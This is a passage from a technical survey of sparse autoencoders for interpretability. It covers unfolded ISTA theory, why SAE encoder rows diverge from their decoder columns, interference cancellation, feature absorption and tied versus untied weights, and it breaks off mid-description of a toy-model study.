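Theorists studying learned versions of ISTA arrived at encoders of this kind by asking which weights make the iteration converge quickly. Gregor and LeCun's LISTA repeats z ← h(W_e x + Sz) with learned matrices and thresholds. In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018), Chen, Wang and colleagues let each layer have its own W_e, S and threshold θ, and asked what form these must take for the output to approach the true code.

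They assume that x = Dz* without noise, and that the output converges uniformly to z* for every code with at most s nonzero entries of bounded size, where s is at least 2. If the matrices S remain bounded, then in the later layers

S → I − W_e D and θ → 0.

The reason is that a late layer must leave the true code z* almost unchanged. For the active entries of a positive code, this means z* = Sz* + W_e Dz* − θ. The same must hold for 2z*, which doubles every term except θ, so θ must vanish. This leaves z* = (S + W_e D)z* for every sparse code, which is possible only if S = I − W_e D.

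With this relation between the matrices, each layer computes

z ← h(z + W_e(x − Dz)).

This is ISTA with a free matrix W_e in place of ηDᵀ. The dictionary D is still used to compute the remainder x − Dz, but the rows of W_e that multiply the remainder need not be parallel to the columns of D. In a 16-layer LISTA that Chen and colleagues trained without imposing the relation, the learned matrices approached it in the later layers and the thresholds approached zero. According to *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021), the condition extends an earlier result for iterative hard thresholding, whose first step resembles a JumpReLU encoder.

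Chen and colleagues then show that a suitable W_e makes the error shrink quickly. Among all encoders with self-gains of 1, they choose one that minimizes the largest absolute cross-gain. They call this minimum the generalized mutual coherence, μ̃. It is never larger than the ordinary coherence μ, since the tied encoder is one of the candidates. For the two-feature example, μ is 0.6 and μ̃ is 0.

If s < (1 + 1/μ̃)/2, thresholds can be chosen so that no absent feature ever becomes active and the bound on the error is multiplied by μ̃(2s − 1) at each layer, until only an error proportional to the noise remains. With μ̃ = 0.1 and s = 3, this factor is 0.5. ISTA's general guarantee is much weaker, because its bound falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

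The limit on s is the condition for one-step recovery of equally strong features, with μ̃ in place of μ. The first layer computes h(W_e x), the one-step encoder with untied weights. If the strongest possible feature has strength 1, the first threshold is μ̃s, or 0.3 in the example. This threshold excludes all false activations, but only features stronger than 0.5 are certain to pass it. Later layers have lower thresholds, so they can detect weaker features.

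Choosing W_e freely cannot remove the worst-case limit on the number of active features. By the rank bound, μ̃ is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), the same as the Welch bound on μ. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the theorem can therefore cover at most 26 active features, whatever the encoder. Choosing the encoder freely helps most when a few unusually large overlaps in the dictionary make μ much larger than this bound.

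In *ALISTA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) compute the encoder from the dictionary alone. They prove that all layers can share one matrix W_e, multiplied by a step size γ for each layer. Under the same limit on s and without noise, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer if γ is between 0 and 2/(1 + μ̃(2s − 1)), and the bound is best at γ = 1. They also prove that if the weights avoid false activations, then with high probability the error cannot shrink faster than by a constant factor per layer. This second theorem excludes weights that could cancel an error completely in one step, as the dual basis can.

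Minimizing the largest cross-gain is slow for big dictionaries, so analytic LISTA (ALISTA) instead minimizes the sum of squared cross-gains, again with self-gains fixed at 1. Borobia and colleagues give the closed-form solution to this problem, so ALISTA's encoder rows are (DDᵀ)⁻¹d_i/h_i. These rows are parallel to the dictionary columns if the dictionary is evenly spread, but generally not otherwise. Training only has to find a step size and a threshold for each layer, which is 32 numbers for 16 layers.

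Liu and colleagues tested this with 500 random columns in 250 dimensions and about 50 active features per input. Without noise, ALISTA ended with a lower error than the networks with learned matrices, and with noise it performed about as well as the best of them. It trained in six minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for Chen and colleagues' network. ALISTA worked even though the theorem covers at most 11 active features for a dictionary of this size. But the test favoured untied weights more than a typical SAE would. With m = 2n, as in this test, the best rows halve the squared cross-gains of a random tied encoder, while with m = 8n they reduce them by only an eighth.

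ALISTA also requires a known dictionary before it can compute the encoder. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) notes that the original LISTA left its matrices free because sparse coding does not assume a known or fixed dictionary. An SAE's decoder, which is its dictionary, also changes throughout training, so its encoder has to change with it.

*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) reports that ALISTA fails when the target is the minimizer of the sparse coding objective F instead of the true code. At the minimizer z, the remainder r = x − Dz satisfies d_iᵀr = λ for every active feature. A layer with rows η_i d_i and thresholds η_i λ leaves z unchanged for every input. If a row w_i is not parallel to d_i, w_iᵀr varies from input to input, so no fixed threshold can leave z unchanged for all of them. The paper therefore keeps the rows parallel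 to the dictionary columns and learns only the step sizes. An SAE's training loss resembles F, but its encoder stops after one pass and never has to leave a minimizer unchanged, so this argument is not a reason to keep its rows parallel to the decoder columns.

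## Do trained encoders turn away from their decoders to cancel interference?

Trained encoder rows do point at an angle to their decoder columns. Published averages of the encoder-decoder cosine mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.8, or angles of roughly 60 to 37 degrees. Showing that interference is the reason is harder, because the cosine measures how far a row has turned but not what it has turned away from. The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment that Costa and Tolooshams published in September 2026. Their untied encoder rows respond only weakly to latents that are often active at the same time as their own, even though the decoder columns of such latents tend to overlap.

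### Similar features need different detectors

In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, which has 512 latents, a single latent responds to base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In their dictionary with 4,096 latents, three latents respond to base64, one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode to ordinary text. The letter and digit latents predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues found that similar features have decoder columns with small angles between them, and suggest this is because such features affect the model's behaviour in similar ways.

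Features with similar effects need similar decoder columns, but the encoder still has to distinguish them, as with a letter and a digit. Suppose that two decoder columns have a cosine of 0.8, that the strengths of the two features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The decoder columns are 37 degrees apart, while the best linear encoder rows, K⁻¹d_i, are 76 degrees apart (cosine 0.25). Each row is still only 19 degrees from its own column (cosine 0.94). An encoder can therefore separate two similar features well without having a low encoder-decoder cosine.

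### Measured cosines

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, measured the cosine in 2023 for a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. He had trained an SAE on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model with GELU neurons, which use a smoothed version of ReLU. The median cosine was 0.5, excluding the more than half of latents that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. There seemed to be a second, smaller cluster near 0.75, which Nanda could not explain. He took the low median as a sign that the encoder direction is optimized for detecting a feature, while the decoder approximates the feature's own direction.

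O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE on text embeddings of 153,000 abstracts of machine-learning papers, each abstract represented by a single vector of 1,536 numbers. The SAE had 9,216 latents, 64 of them active at a time. The mean cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.57. Latents whose decoder columns overlapped more with their most similar other column tended to have lower cosines, as the interference explanation predicts, but O'Neill and colleagues describe the correlation as slight.

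*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports the most recent figures, for two released collections of SAEs. In Gemma Scope, trained on Gemma-2-9B, the mean cosine is about 0.8 in most layers but about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values at every depth.

These figures are not directly comparable, partly because the SAEs were initialized differently. O'Neill and colleagues started each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so training must have caused the cosine to fall from 1 to 0.57. Nanda periodically gave new weights to latents that were almost never active. If a latent's row and column start out unrelated, a cosine of 0.5 may partly mean that training has not finished aligning them.

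The activation function also matters. Nanda's encoder used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, while O'Neill and colleagues used TopK. The two rules remove different false responses and leave different amounts of interference for the encoder rows to cancel. The layer can matter just as much, because the means within Gemma Scope differ across layers by about as much as they do between studies.

Liu and Deng studied whether a latent's encoder row and decoder column give different information about it, not whether interference turns the encoder. They compared each encoder row with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. They compared each decoder column with the unembedding vectors, which convert the final activations into predictions. A latent passed either test if its ten best-matching tokens were similar in both spelling and embedding, and its scores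 were concentrated on few tokens.

In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many latents pass the encoder test and almost none pass the decoder test. By the last layer, more than half pass the decoder test and hardly any pass the encoder test. This pattern may reflect a division of labour between reading and writing, but it is weak evidence about why Llama's encoder rows have turned. Llama's embedding and unembedding vectors differ, so the two tests could disagree even if every encoder row equalled its decoder column. Gemma-2 uses the same vectors for both, and its pass rates on the two tests are similar across the layers.

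### How far should interference turn a row?

We can judge whether 0.57 is a large turn by comparing it with the turn that interference would produce. If the decoder columns are random and equally important, the encoder row with the smallest sum of squared cross-gains has a cosine of about √(1 − n/m) with its own column. As the number of columns grows, they cover all directions more evenly, so turning a row helps less.

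| SAE | Dimensions n | Latents m | Cosine for random columns | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text embeddings | 1,536 | 9,216 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 16,384 | 0.88 | about 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 0.94 | well below Gemma |

The Gemma encoder rows have turned slightly further from their decoder columns than they would need to if the columns were random, and the rows in the other two sets have turned much further. Llama also has a lower cosine than Gemma, although its larger dictionary should have given it a higher one.

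Real features are not equally important, though. A few strong and frequent features can make the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the best row K⁻¹d_i turns away from the high-variance directions. If a decoder column has two thirds of its squared length in directions with a hundred times the variance of the rest, its cosine with the best row is 0.59. Interference can explain a mean cosine of 0.57 if the activations vary unevenly enough, but other causes could produce the same number.

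This may also be why O'Neill and colleagues found only a slight correlation. The overlap with the nearest decoder column doesn't measure how often the two latents are active together. A close neighbour that is never active on the same input as a latent may still cause false responses, but it adds nothing to the latent's error while the latent is active. Testing the explanation requires combining overlaps with activity, as Costa and Tolooshams do.

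### The balance equation

Costa and Tolooshams begin with an active latent i, whose output is z_i = w_iᵀx + b_i. Here x is the activation vector after subtracting its centre. Write x as the SAE's own reconstruction plus a remainder, x = Dz + r, and substitute:

0 = (w_iᵀd_i − 1)z_i + Σ w_iᵀd_j z_j + b_i + w_iᵀr,

where the sum runs over the other active latents j. The first term is the self-response mismatch, which is zero if the latent's self-gain is 1. The second is the incoming cross-talk, meaning everything the other latents' decoder columns add to latent i's input. The third is the bias. The last, the residual coupling, is the latent's response to whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

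The equation is an identity that holds for every active latent in every SAE, trained or not, so it doesn't predict anything by itself. It is useful because its four terms must add up to zero. If cross-talk is positive, at least one of the other three must be negative.

To get predictions, Costa and Tolooshams also assume that on each input the SAE gives its active latents the values that minimize the squared error. The remainder r is then perpendicular to every active decoder column, since otherwise changing one of the values would reduce the error. The residual coupling is therefore zero for an active latent whose encoder row is parallel to its decoder column, but a row that points in another direction can still have a nonzero inner product with r.

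### Four ways to deal with cross-talk

Costa and Tolooshams start from the most constrained encoder, with W = Dᵀ, unit-length decoder columns and no bias. Its self-gains are 1 and its residual coupling is zero, so the cross-talk must also be zero. If the codes for a given set of active latents vary enough, this requires those latents' decoder columns to be perpendicular. Because the encoder has no free parameters of its own, the SAE can meet this requirement only by changing its dictionary.

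Gradient descent pushes in this direction. When exactly two latents are active, Costa and Tolooshams show that a small gradient step with learning rate ε multiplies their overlap by about

1 − 2ε‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖².

For two columns with an overlap of 0.6, whose latents are both active with strength 1, the squared length is 0.8. A learning rate of 0.01 then reduces the overlap by 1.6% per step. This reduction happens only on inputs where both latents are active, so columns whose latents are never active together can stay overlapping.

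The other three routes change the encoder and leave the decoder columns where they are. The first is a bias. With tied directions of length one, the balance gives

b_i = −average of Σ d_iᵀd_j z_j,

where the average covers the inputs on which latent i is active.

The encoder can also change the length of a row. If w_i = α_i d_i and there is no bias, the predicted length is

α_i = average z_i / (average z_i + average of Σ d_iᵀd_j z_j).

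Positive cross-talk makes the row shorter than 1 and negative cross-talk makes it longer.

Finally, the encoder can use different directions from the decoder. Its rows can then approach the dual basis of the latents that are active together, which gives self-gains of 1 and cross-gains of 0.

The pair d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) shows the difference. Suppose the two features usually appear together with strength 1, and set the biases and row lengths accordingly:

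| Encoder | Strengths 1 and 1 | Strengths 1 and 0.5 | Feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| tied, no bias | (1.6, 1.6) | (1.3, 1.1) | (1, 0.6) |
| bias of −0.6 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.4, 0) |
| row length 0.625 | (1, 1) | (0.81, 0.69) | (0.63, 0.38) |
| separate directions | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

All three remedies are exact for the usual input, but only separate encoder directions stay exact when the feature strengths change. When there are more features than dimensions, no fixed set of encoder rows can stay exact for every combination of features.

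Costa and Tolooshams also examine a tied model in which the columns may have any length. Since the encoder and decoder share each column, shortening it weakens both the latent's response to the input and its contribution to the reconstruction. For two equally active latents with an overlap of 0.6, training stops pushing the columns towards perpendicular when both lengths fall to 0.79, where the pair reconstructs its usual input exactly. If the columns are shorter still, the overlap grows, because they have to point in more similar directions to reconstruct enough of x.

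### The experiment

To see which routes training takes, Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with a target of 40 active at a time. Each run used 200 million tokens.

Costa and Tolooshams compared four SAE families: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, for an average of 40 per input. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct x from nested subsets of their latents. Within each family, they trained five versions that differed in what training could change in the encoder. All versions started with W = Dᵀ and no bias, and kept their decoder columns at length one.

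This design removes most of the differences that make the published cosines hard to compare. The table gives the share of variance that each SAE left unexplained on held-out text:

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tied | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| tied, with bias | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| tied, with free row lengths | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
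| tied, with both | 8.5% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| untied, no bias | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Tying the weights completely hurts performance, but the encoder can regain most of what it loses without having its own directions. In every family, adding only a bias to the tied encoder gives more than 80% of the improvement that untying gives. With both a bias and free row lengths, the tied BatchTopK encoder does as well as the untied one. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying did no harm on the residual stream, which is consistent with these results because their tied encoders had biases.

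The untied encoders also had more dead latents. On the held-out text, 0.5% to 6% of latents never activated in three of the untied families and 18% never activated in JumpReLU, compared with less than 1% in every tied version. None of these runs used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

### Did the biases and row lengths cancel cross-talk?

In the tied SAEs with a bias, the predicted biases closely matched the learned ones. The average difference was 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.11 to 0.14 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU.

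The match between the predicted and learned biases doesn't show that the code was close to optimal on individual inputs. The difference between the two biases is exactly the average residual coupling, d_iᵀr. In an SAE without a penalty on the size of the code, that average also determines the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to b_i, so training pushes the difference towards zero. The formula also follows from the earlier condition for a trained bias, with λ = 0 and w_i = d_i, and that derivation did not assume an optimal code for each input. The match confirms that training had nearly settled and that the bias was absorbing the average cross-talk, as it must.

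This may also explain why Matryoshka SAEs fit less well. They have to reconstruct x from the first 512 latents alone, and again from several larger groups, so each bias has to suit several remainders at once.

The prediction for row lengths is a somewhat stronger test. When training settles, the gradient with respect to α_i is zero, so an average of d_iᵀr weighted toward inputs with large z_i is also zero. The formula requires the unweighted average to be zero, which does not necessarily follow. The predicted lengths still tracked the learned ones, with average discrepancies of 0.03 to 0.06 for TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11 to 0.15 for the other two families.

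### What happens when the encoder can turn

For the decoder, Costa and Tolooshams measure how much each pair of latents interacts in the reconstruction. They define the effective interference of latents i and j as

I_ij = d_iᵀd_j · average of z_i z_j.

This quantity is large only if the two columns overlap and the latents are strongly active together. It describes how the two contributions combine in the output. Unlike a cross-gain, it does not describe an encoder's response to the wrong feature, and a large value need not mean an error.

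In the constrained SAEs, the squared overlaps across the whole dictionary grew during training, while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. As the first route predicts, the overlaps became concentrated between latents that were seldom or weakly active together, and pairs with strong joint activity mostly had overlaps that were near zero or slightly negative.

When Costa and Tolooshams untied the encoder, many of these strongly co-active pairs had decoder columns with a positive overlap, but their cross-gains w_iᵀd_j were concentrated near zero. This result bears most directly on whether encoders turn to cancel interference. In a tied encoder with unit-length rows, the cross-gain equals the overlap. The untied encoders started with W = Dᵀ, so training must have produced the difference between overlap and cross-gain.

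Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so most cross-gains are small in any encoder whose rows are not very long. Near-zero cross-gains alone would therefore be weak evidence that the encoder cancels interference. Comparing them with the decoder overlaps for the same strongly co-active pairs is more informative, because the overlaps are shifted towards positive values and the cross-gains are not. Costa and Tolooshams point out that this is consistent with an approximate dual basis for the active latents but does not prove that the encoder has found one for each active set.

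The interactions between decoder columns are large. The squared length of the reconstruction is the sum of z_i² for each latent and 2z_i z_j d_iᵀd_j for each pair. For two latents with an overlap of 0.6 and strengths of 1, the total is 3.2, of which the pair term contributes 1.2. In the untied SAEs, the absolute values of the pair terms summed to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length. Their net sum was about 15–25%, so the positive terms outweighed the negative ones.

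In the tied versions, sizable positive and negative terms largely cancelled, especially for JumpReLU, so a small net value can hide strong interactions. Allowing a bias, free row lengths or separate directions shifted the balance towards positive terms in all four families, and separate directions produced the largest positive share. The untied SAEs had the most positive interaction but also the lowest or joint-lowest reconstruction error, so a large net value does not necessarily mean worse reconstruction.

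If each latent's encoder direction had to match its decoder column, two features that often appear together would need nearly perpendicular columns. If the two directions can differ, the features' decoder columns can overlap while the encoder still separates them. A large overlap between two decoder columns therefore does not prove that the encoder confuses the two latents.

### Other models and settings

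Costa and Tolooshams found a similar pattern on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with 1,000 latents, 10 of them active at a time. Interference was lowest in the fully tied version and rose as the encoder became freer.

Costa and Tolooshams also examined released SAEs from SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. These also had substantial effective interference, generally more than Costa and Tolooshams' own untied SAEs. Their developers had trained them for longer, with learned centring biases and in some cases an auxiliary loss for dead latents. All the released SAEs are untied, so without tied versions for comparison, we can't tell how much of the interaction comes from separate encoder directions.

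In further TopK runs, Costa and Tolooshams varied the number of active latents and the dictionary size. With more latents active, pairs of latents were active together more often but less strongly, and the average overlap between decoder columns generally fell in the versions with a bias, free row lengths or separate directions. The net interference followed no consistent trend, so its size at k = 40 and 16,384 latents is a poor guide to its size in other SAEs.

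Most of these results come from a single training run per setting. Costa and Tolooshams used three runs only to measure how overlap and effective interference change during training. The overall trends were stable across those runs, but the dictionaries varied. On average, a decoder column's closest match in another run had a cosine of 0.71 for JumpReLU and only 0.43 for Matryoshka. The results are therefore better evidence about populations of latents than about any particular latent.

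### What the theory leaves out

The balance equation covers only active latents, but an encoder also has to keep latents inactive when their features are absent. A false response that passes the threshold becomes part of the code z, and the equation does not distinguish it from correct activity. The equation therefore cannot show whether an encoder row turned to prevent false responses, to improve the values of correct ones, or both.

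The cross-gains are also measured against the SAE's own decoder columns. Nobody knows the true features of Pythia-160M, so a cross-gain of zero means only that the encoder doesn't respond to another learned direction, which may or may not correspond to a feature. If one latent has absorbed part of another's feature, the encoder can separate the two latents perfectly and still give incorrect values for the features.

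Costa and Tolooshams assume that the code is optimal for each input's active latents, but this was only approximately true in their SAEs. The average response of the active decoder columns to the remainder fell during training but did not reach zero. Their result on perpendicular columns covers an even narrower case, one small gradient step on one input with two active latents. The actual training used large batches, the Adam optimizer and about 40 active latents per input, and the set of active latents could change at any step.

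The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder's direction. Untying frees both the length and the direction of each row, and the untied version had no bias, so its rows had to compensate for average cross-talk that a bias could have subtracted. Most SAEs in use have both an untied encoder and a bias, so their rows may need to turn less. The experiment did not include an untied encoder with a bias, whose rows could be compared with the directions K⁻¹d_i predicted from interference. Costa and Tolooshams conclude that their results support the proposed mechanisms but do not identify which one is responsible.

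## Could the divergence have other causes?

An encoder row can turn away from its decoder column even when there is no interference to cancel. The best-documented case is feature absorption, in which a latent stays inactive although its feature is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *A is for Absorption* by testing how well SAE latents recognize the first letter of a token, a task with a known answer for every token. One latent in Gemma Scope seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on a few of them, such as "short". On those tokens, a more specific latent supplied the general feature's direction instead. They also found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem.

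### A general feature and a specific one

Suppose a language model has a feature for animals with direction (1, 0) and a feature for dogs with direction (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog gives x = (1, 1), and a text about any other animal gives x = (1, 0). An SAE with one latent for each feature would activate both latents on a dog, with outputs that add up to 2. This SAE does it with less:

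| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column | Output for another animal | Output for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| dog | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

It reconstructs both inputs exactly, but the outputs for a dog add up to only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower. In a TopK SAE, it would free one of the k places for another latent.

The encoder-decoder cosine is 0.71 for both latents. Interference cannot be the reason, because the features are perpendicular. Turning the encoder rows removed a false signal in the earlier example of two features with an overlap of 0.6, but here it hides a true one. Anyone who used the animal latent to find texts about animals would miss those about dogs.

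The weights alone do not distinguish an absorbing SAE from one that has learned to separate two overlapping features. In the table, the absorbing SAE's two decoder columns overlap by 0.71, and its two encoder rows are their dual basis, with self-gains of 1 and cross-gains of 0. However, the absorbing SAE's two latents are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams found near-zero cross-gains between latents that are strongly active together, which complete absorption cannot produce.

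### Absorption in a toy model

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. They gave four features perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents and a penalty on the sum of the outputs. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, both the encoder and the decoder recovered all four directions.

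They then let feature 1 appear only with feature 0, still in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder column, but its encoder row gained a negative component along feature 1. The latent for feature 1 kept its encoder row, but its decoder column became a mixture of both features. When both features were present with strength 1, only the latent for feature 1 was active, with an output of 1.42. Gradient descent had found the solution in the table above.

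Absorption is less complete when the strength of the general feature varies, because the specific latent writes both features in a fixed ratio and the general latent has to supply the difference. In one run, the strength of the general feature, feature 0, had a standard deviation of 0.1. With the specific feature at strength 1, the general latent output 0.20 when feature 0 had strength 1, 0.10 when it had strength 0.9, and 0 when it had strength 0.75. The general and specific latents are therefore sometimes active together, so co-activation does not rule out partial absorption.

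The features also need not always appear together. When 5% of feature 1's appearances were without feature 0, the general latent still activated on inputs with both features under a weak penalty, but at 0.61 instead of 1. Under a penalty four times as strong, it did not activate on those inputs.

### Why tying helps, and when it fails

Absorption needs an encoder that differs from its decoder, and tying the weights removed it in these experiments. The animal example shows why. A tied SAE without biases can reconstruct both kinds of input exactly only if its two columns are perpendicular. With the true directions, the outputs add up to 2 for dogs and 1 for other animals. If both columns are instead rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), the outputs add up to 1.41 for either input. The true directions therefore have the lower average penalty if fewer than 41% of the animals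 are dogs. The corresponding share in the toy model was 20%.

If dogs are more common than that, the turned columns have the lower penalty, and the first latent does not activate on dogs even though its encoder and decoder are identical. Tying increases the penalty for this kind of error but does not rule it out.

*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the toy models, found a related failure when the SAE has fewer latents than features. It used 20 perpendicular features and a tied SAE with five latents. With independent features, the SAE recovered the five that mattered most for the squared error. When feature 12 accompanied features 5 and 7, the latents for 5 and 7 each absorbed part of feature 12. Each also gained a negative component of the other, probably because the SAE would otherwise add feature 12 twice when both were active. The five columns were still perpendicular, so a penalty on overlaps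 would not have helped.

An untied SAE with a single latent, trained on one general and two specific features, mixed all three. Its encoder and decoder were nearly identical, so a high encoder-decoder cosine doesn't prove that a latent represents a single feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this mixing of correlated features as a separate problem from absorption. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, affects the encoder and decoder symmetrically and gets worse in narrower SAEs, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, affects them asymmetrically and gets worse in wider SAEs. The paper argues that hedging should be common because SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features.

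Too many latents cause a different problem. With eight latents for four independent features, the untied SAE in *Broken Latents* used a spare latent for the combination of features 0 and 1, and the latents for the individual features did not activate when it was active. Each feature was present in 20% of inputs, so the two occurred together in only 4%. The tied SAE learned the four features, and its other latents died.

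### Is divergence an argument for untying?

Bricken and colleagues took the difference between W and Dᵀ as a reason not to tie them. In the discussion below *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, Chanin and colleagues object that the difference is equally consistent with absorption. Training may use the extra freedom to increase sparsity rather than to represent features better. They asked whether anyone knew of a pattern of feature activity for which an untied SAE finds the right features and a tied one does not, and nobody offered a specific example.

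One reply was that toy models are often too symmetric and too simple for untied weights to be useful, so tying can fix many problems in them that it would not fix in practice. The geometry of the experiments supports this. Four perpendicular features have no interference to cancel. Chanin and colleagues also tried ten features in nine dimensions, optimized to be as close to perpendicular as possible, with overlaps of about ±0.1. Ten such directions cover the space almost evenly, so there was almost no interference for untying to remove, but untying still made absorption possible.

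Even so, the tied SAE's squared error was no longer zero in that experiment, though it recovered all ten directions. In the untied SAE, the encoder row for the general feature had turned away from the specific feature it was hiding and also from the other eight, so both causes affected that row.

The pair of features with an overlap of 0.6 could be the missing example, if both vary independently in strength. An untied encoder can recover them exactly by using the dual basis. A tied encoder without biases would need perpendicular columns, so at least one column would point in the wrong direction. Testing whether training finds the untied solution would require an experiment with uneven overlaps.

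Another participant in the discussion pointed out that tied SAEs are much less sparse on real data, and that the features found with untied weights are mostly interpretable and useful. Chanin and colleagues answered that greater sparsity isn't an advantage if it comes from absorption. Some features of a language model, such as "noun", may simply be active often.

### Tied weights on language models

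Tests on real activations confirm that tying has a cost in reconstruction. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, compared tied and untied TopK SAEs on layer 3 of the small language model Pythia-70M. Both had 4,096 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| length of the error relative to the input | 0.388 | 0.342 |
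| language-model performance recovered | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| dead latents | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The second row shows how good the language model's predictions are when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector, on a scale where 0% means replacing the vector with zeros and 100% means leaving it unchanged. The untied SAE's error is 12% shorter, but the predictions improve only slightly. These were short runs, on 200,000 activation vectors.

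*Aligned Training* reports the same trade-off for SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse. The paper's own constraint, which fixes every self-gain at 1 and lets the rows tilt, improved both. This suggests that letting the rows tilt helps, but it doesn't show what the SAE uses the tilt for. Both latents in the animal example have a self-gain of 1, so the constraint permits absorption.

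Better reconstruction cannot answer the question either, because absorption can also improve it. If one latent is active in place of two, a TopK SAE can use the freed slot to reconstruct something else, and a ReLU SAE can achieve the same error with a smaller penalty. The comparison also has to include whether latents are active when their features are present. *Broken Latents* partly did this by training tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. These still showed absorption or something similar, so untied weights cannot be the only cause of such faults in language models.

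### Latents without a useful direction

Some latents have a low encoder-decoder cosine because they never learned a feature. *Aligned Training* measured self-gains in released SAEs for three language models and found two groups of latents, one well aligned and one with self-gains near zero. In a separate set of SAEs, latents with higher self-gains were more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (0.32). Interference and absorption don't explain self-gains near zero, because a latent that hardly responds to its own decoder direction is of little use for reconstruction.

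In 2023, Nanda found an extreme form of this in his replication of Bricken and colleagues' work. The latents that were almost never active had nearly parallel encoder rows, but their decoder columns looked random. The shared encoder direction was the same in runs with different random seeds. Interference should turn each row away from its own neighbours, so it does not explain why thousands of rows would turn the same way.

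In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic traced the shared direction to a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts b_d before encoding, which leaves these neurons with a nearly constant nonzero value. A weight of the opposite sign on such a neuron lowers the latent's input by about the same amount every time, so it acts as an extra negative bias.

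Gradient descent produces such weights even without an explicit objective to learn a bias. Each update that makes a latent less active subtracts a multiple of the current input x̄ from that latent's encoder row. Over many updates, the parts of x̄ that vary tend to cancel, while the constant part accumulates. Training therefore pushes the encoder rows of all such latents in the same direction.

Almost all the other latents in those SAEs put similar weight on the same neurons, but they also had large weights elsewhere. The hidden bias may therefore also lower the cosine of useful latents a little. Nanda's median of 0.5 excludes the rarest latents, but excluding them would not remove this effect on the useful ones.

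### Encoders that respond to length

The dot product of an encoder row with x grows with the length of x, even if the direction of x stays the same. Many language models discard most of this length because they normalize the activation vector before each attention or MLP layer. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths did, measured by KL divergence.

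They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B, replacing the dot product in some of them by

‖x̄‖ᵃ · cos(x̄, w_i),

apart from an overall scale and the encoder bias. With a = 1 this is the usual dot product for a row of length one, and with a = 0 only the direction counts. Training could choose any value of a and settled at about 0.26. When each latent had its own a, the mean was about 0.08 and no value exceeded 0.5.

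At equal reconstruction quality, the best single latent for each labelled concept classified texts with 81% accuracy on average under the new rule and 67% under the old one. Many latents of the standard SAE had no close counterpart in the new one, and these were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activation vectors as on the shortest quarter. The standard SAE did better at recognizing sentiment, so length was useful in some cases.

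A latent can respond to the length of x̄ even when w_i = d_i, because its false responses grow with that length while its bias stays the same. Sensitivity to length is therefore separate from divergence, but it could contribute to it. If the longest vectors share a direction, an encoder row could turn towards that direction and become a length detector, or turn away from it and reduce its false responses.

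### Silent latents with accurate decoders

A latent may also have an accurate decoder column but never activate for the feature it seems to match. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in a toy model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the decoder column with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, then presented the feature alone and checked whether that column's latent activated.

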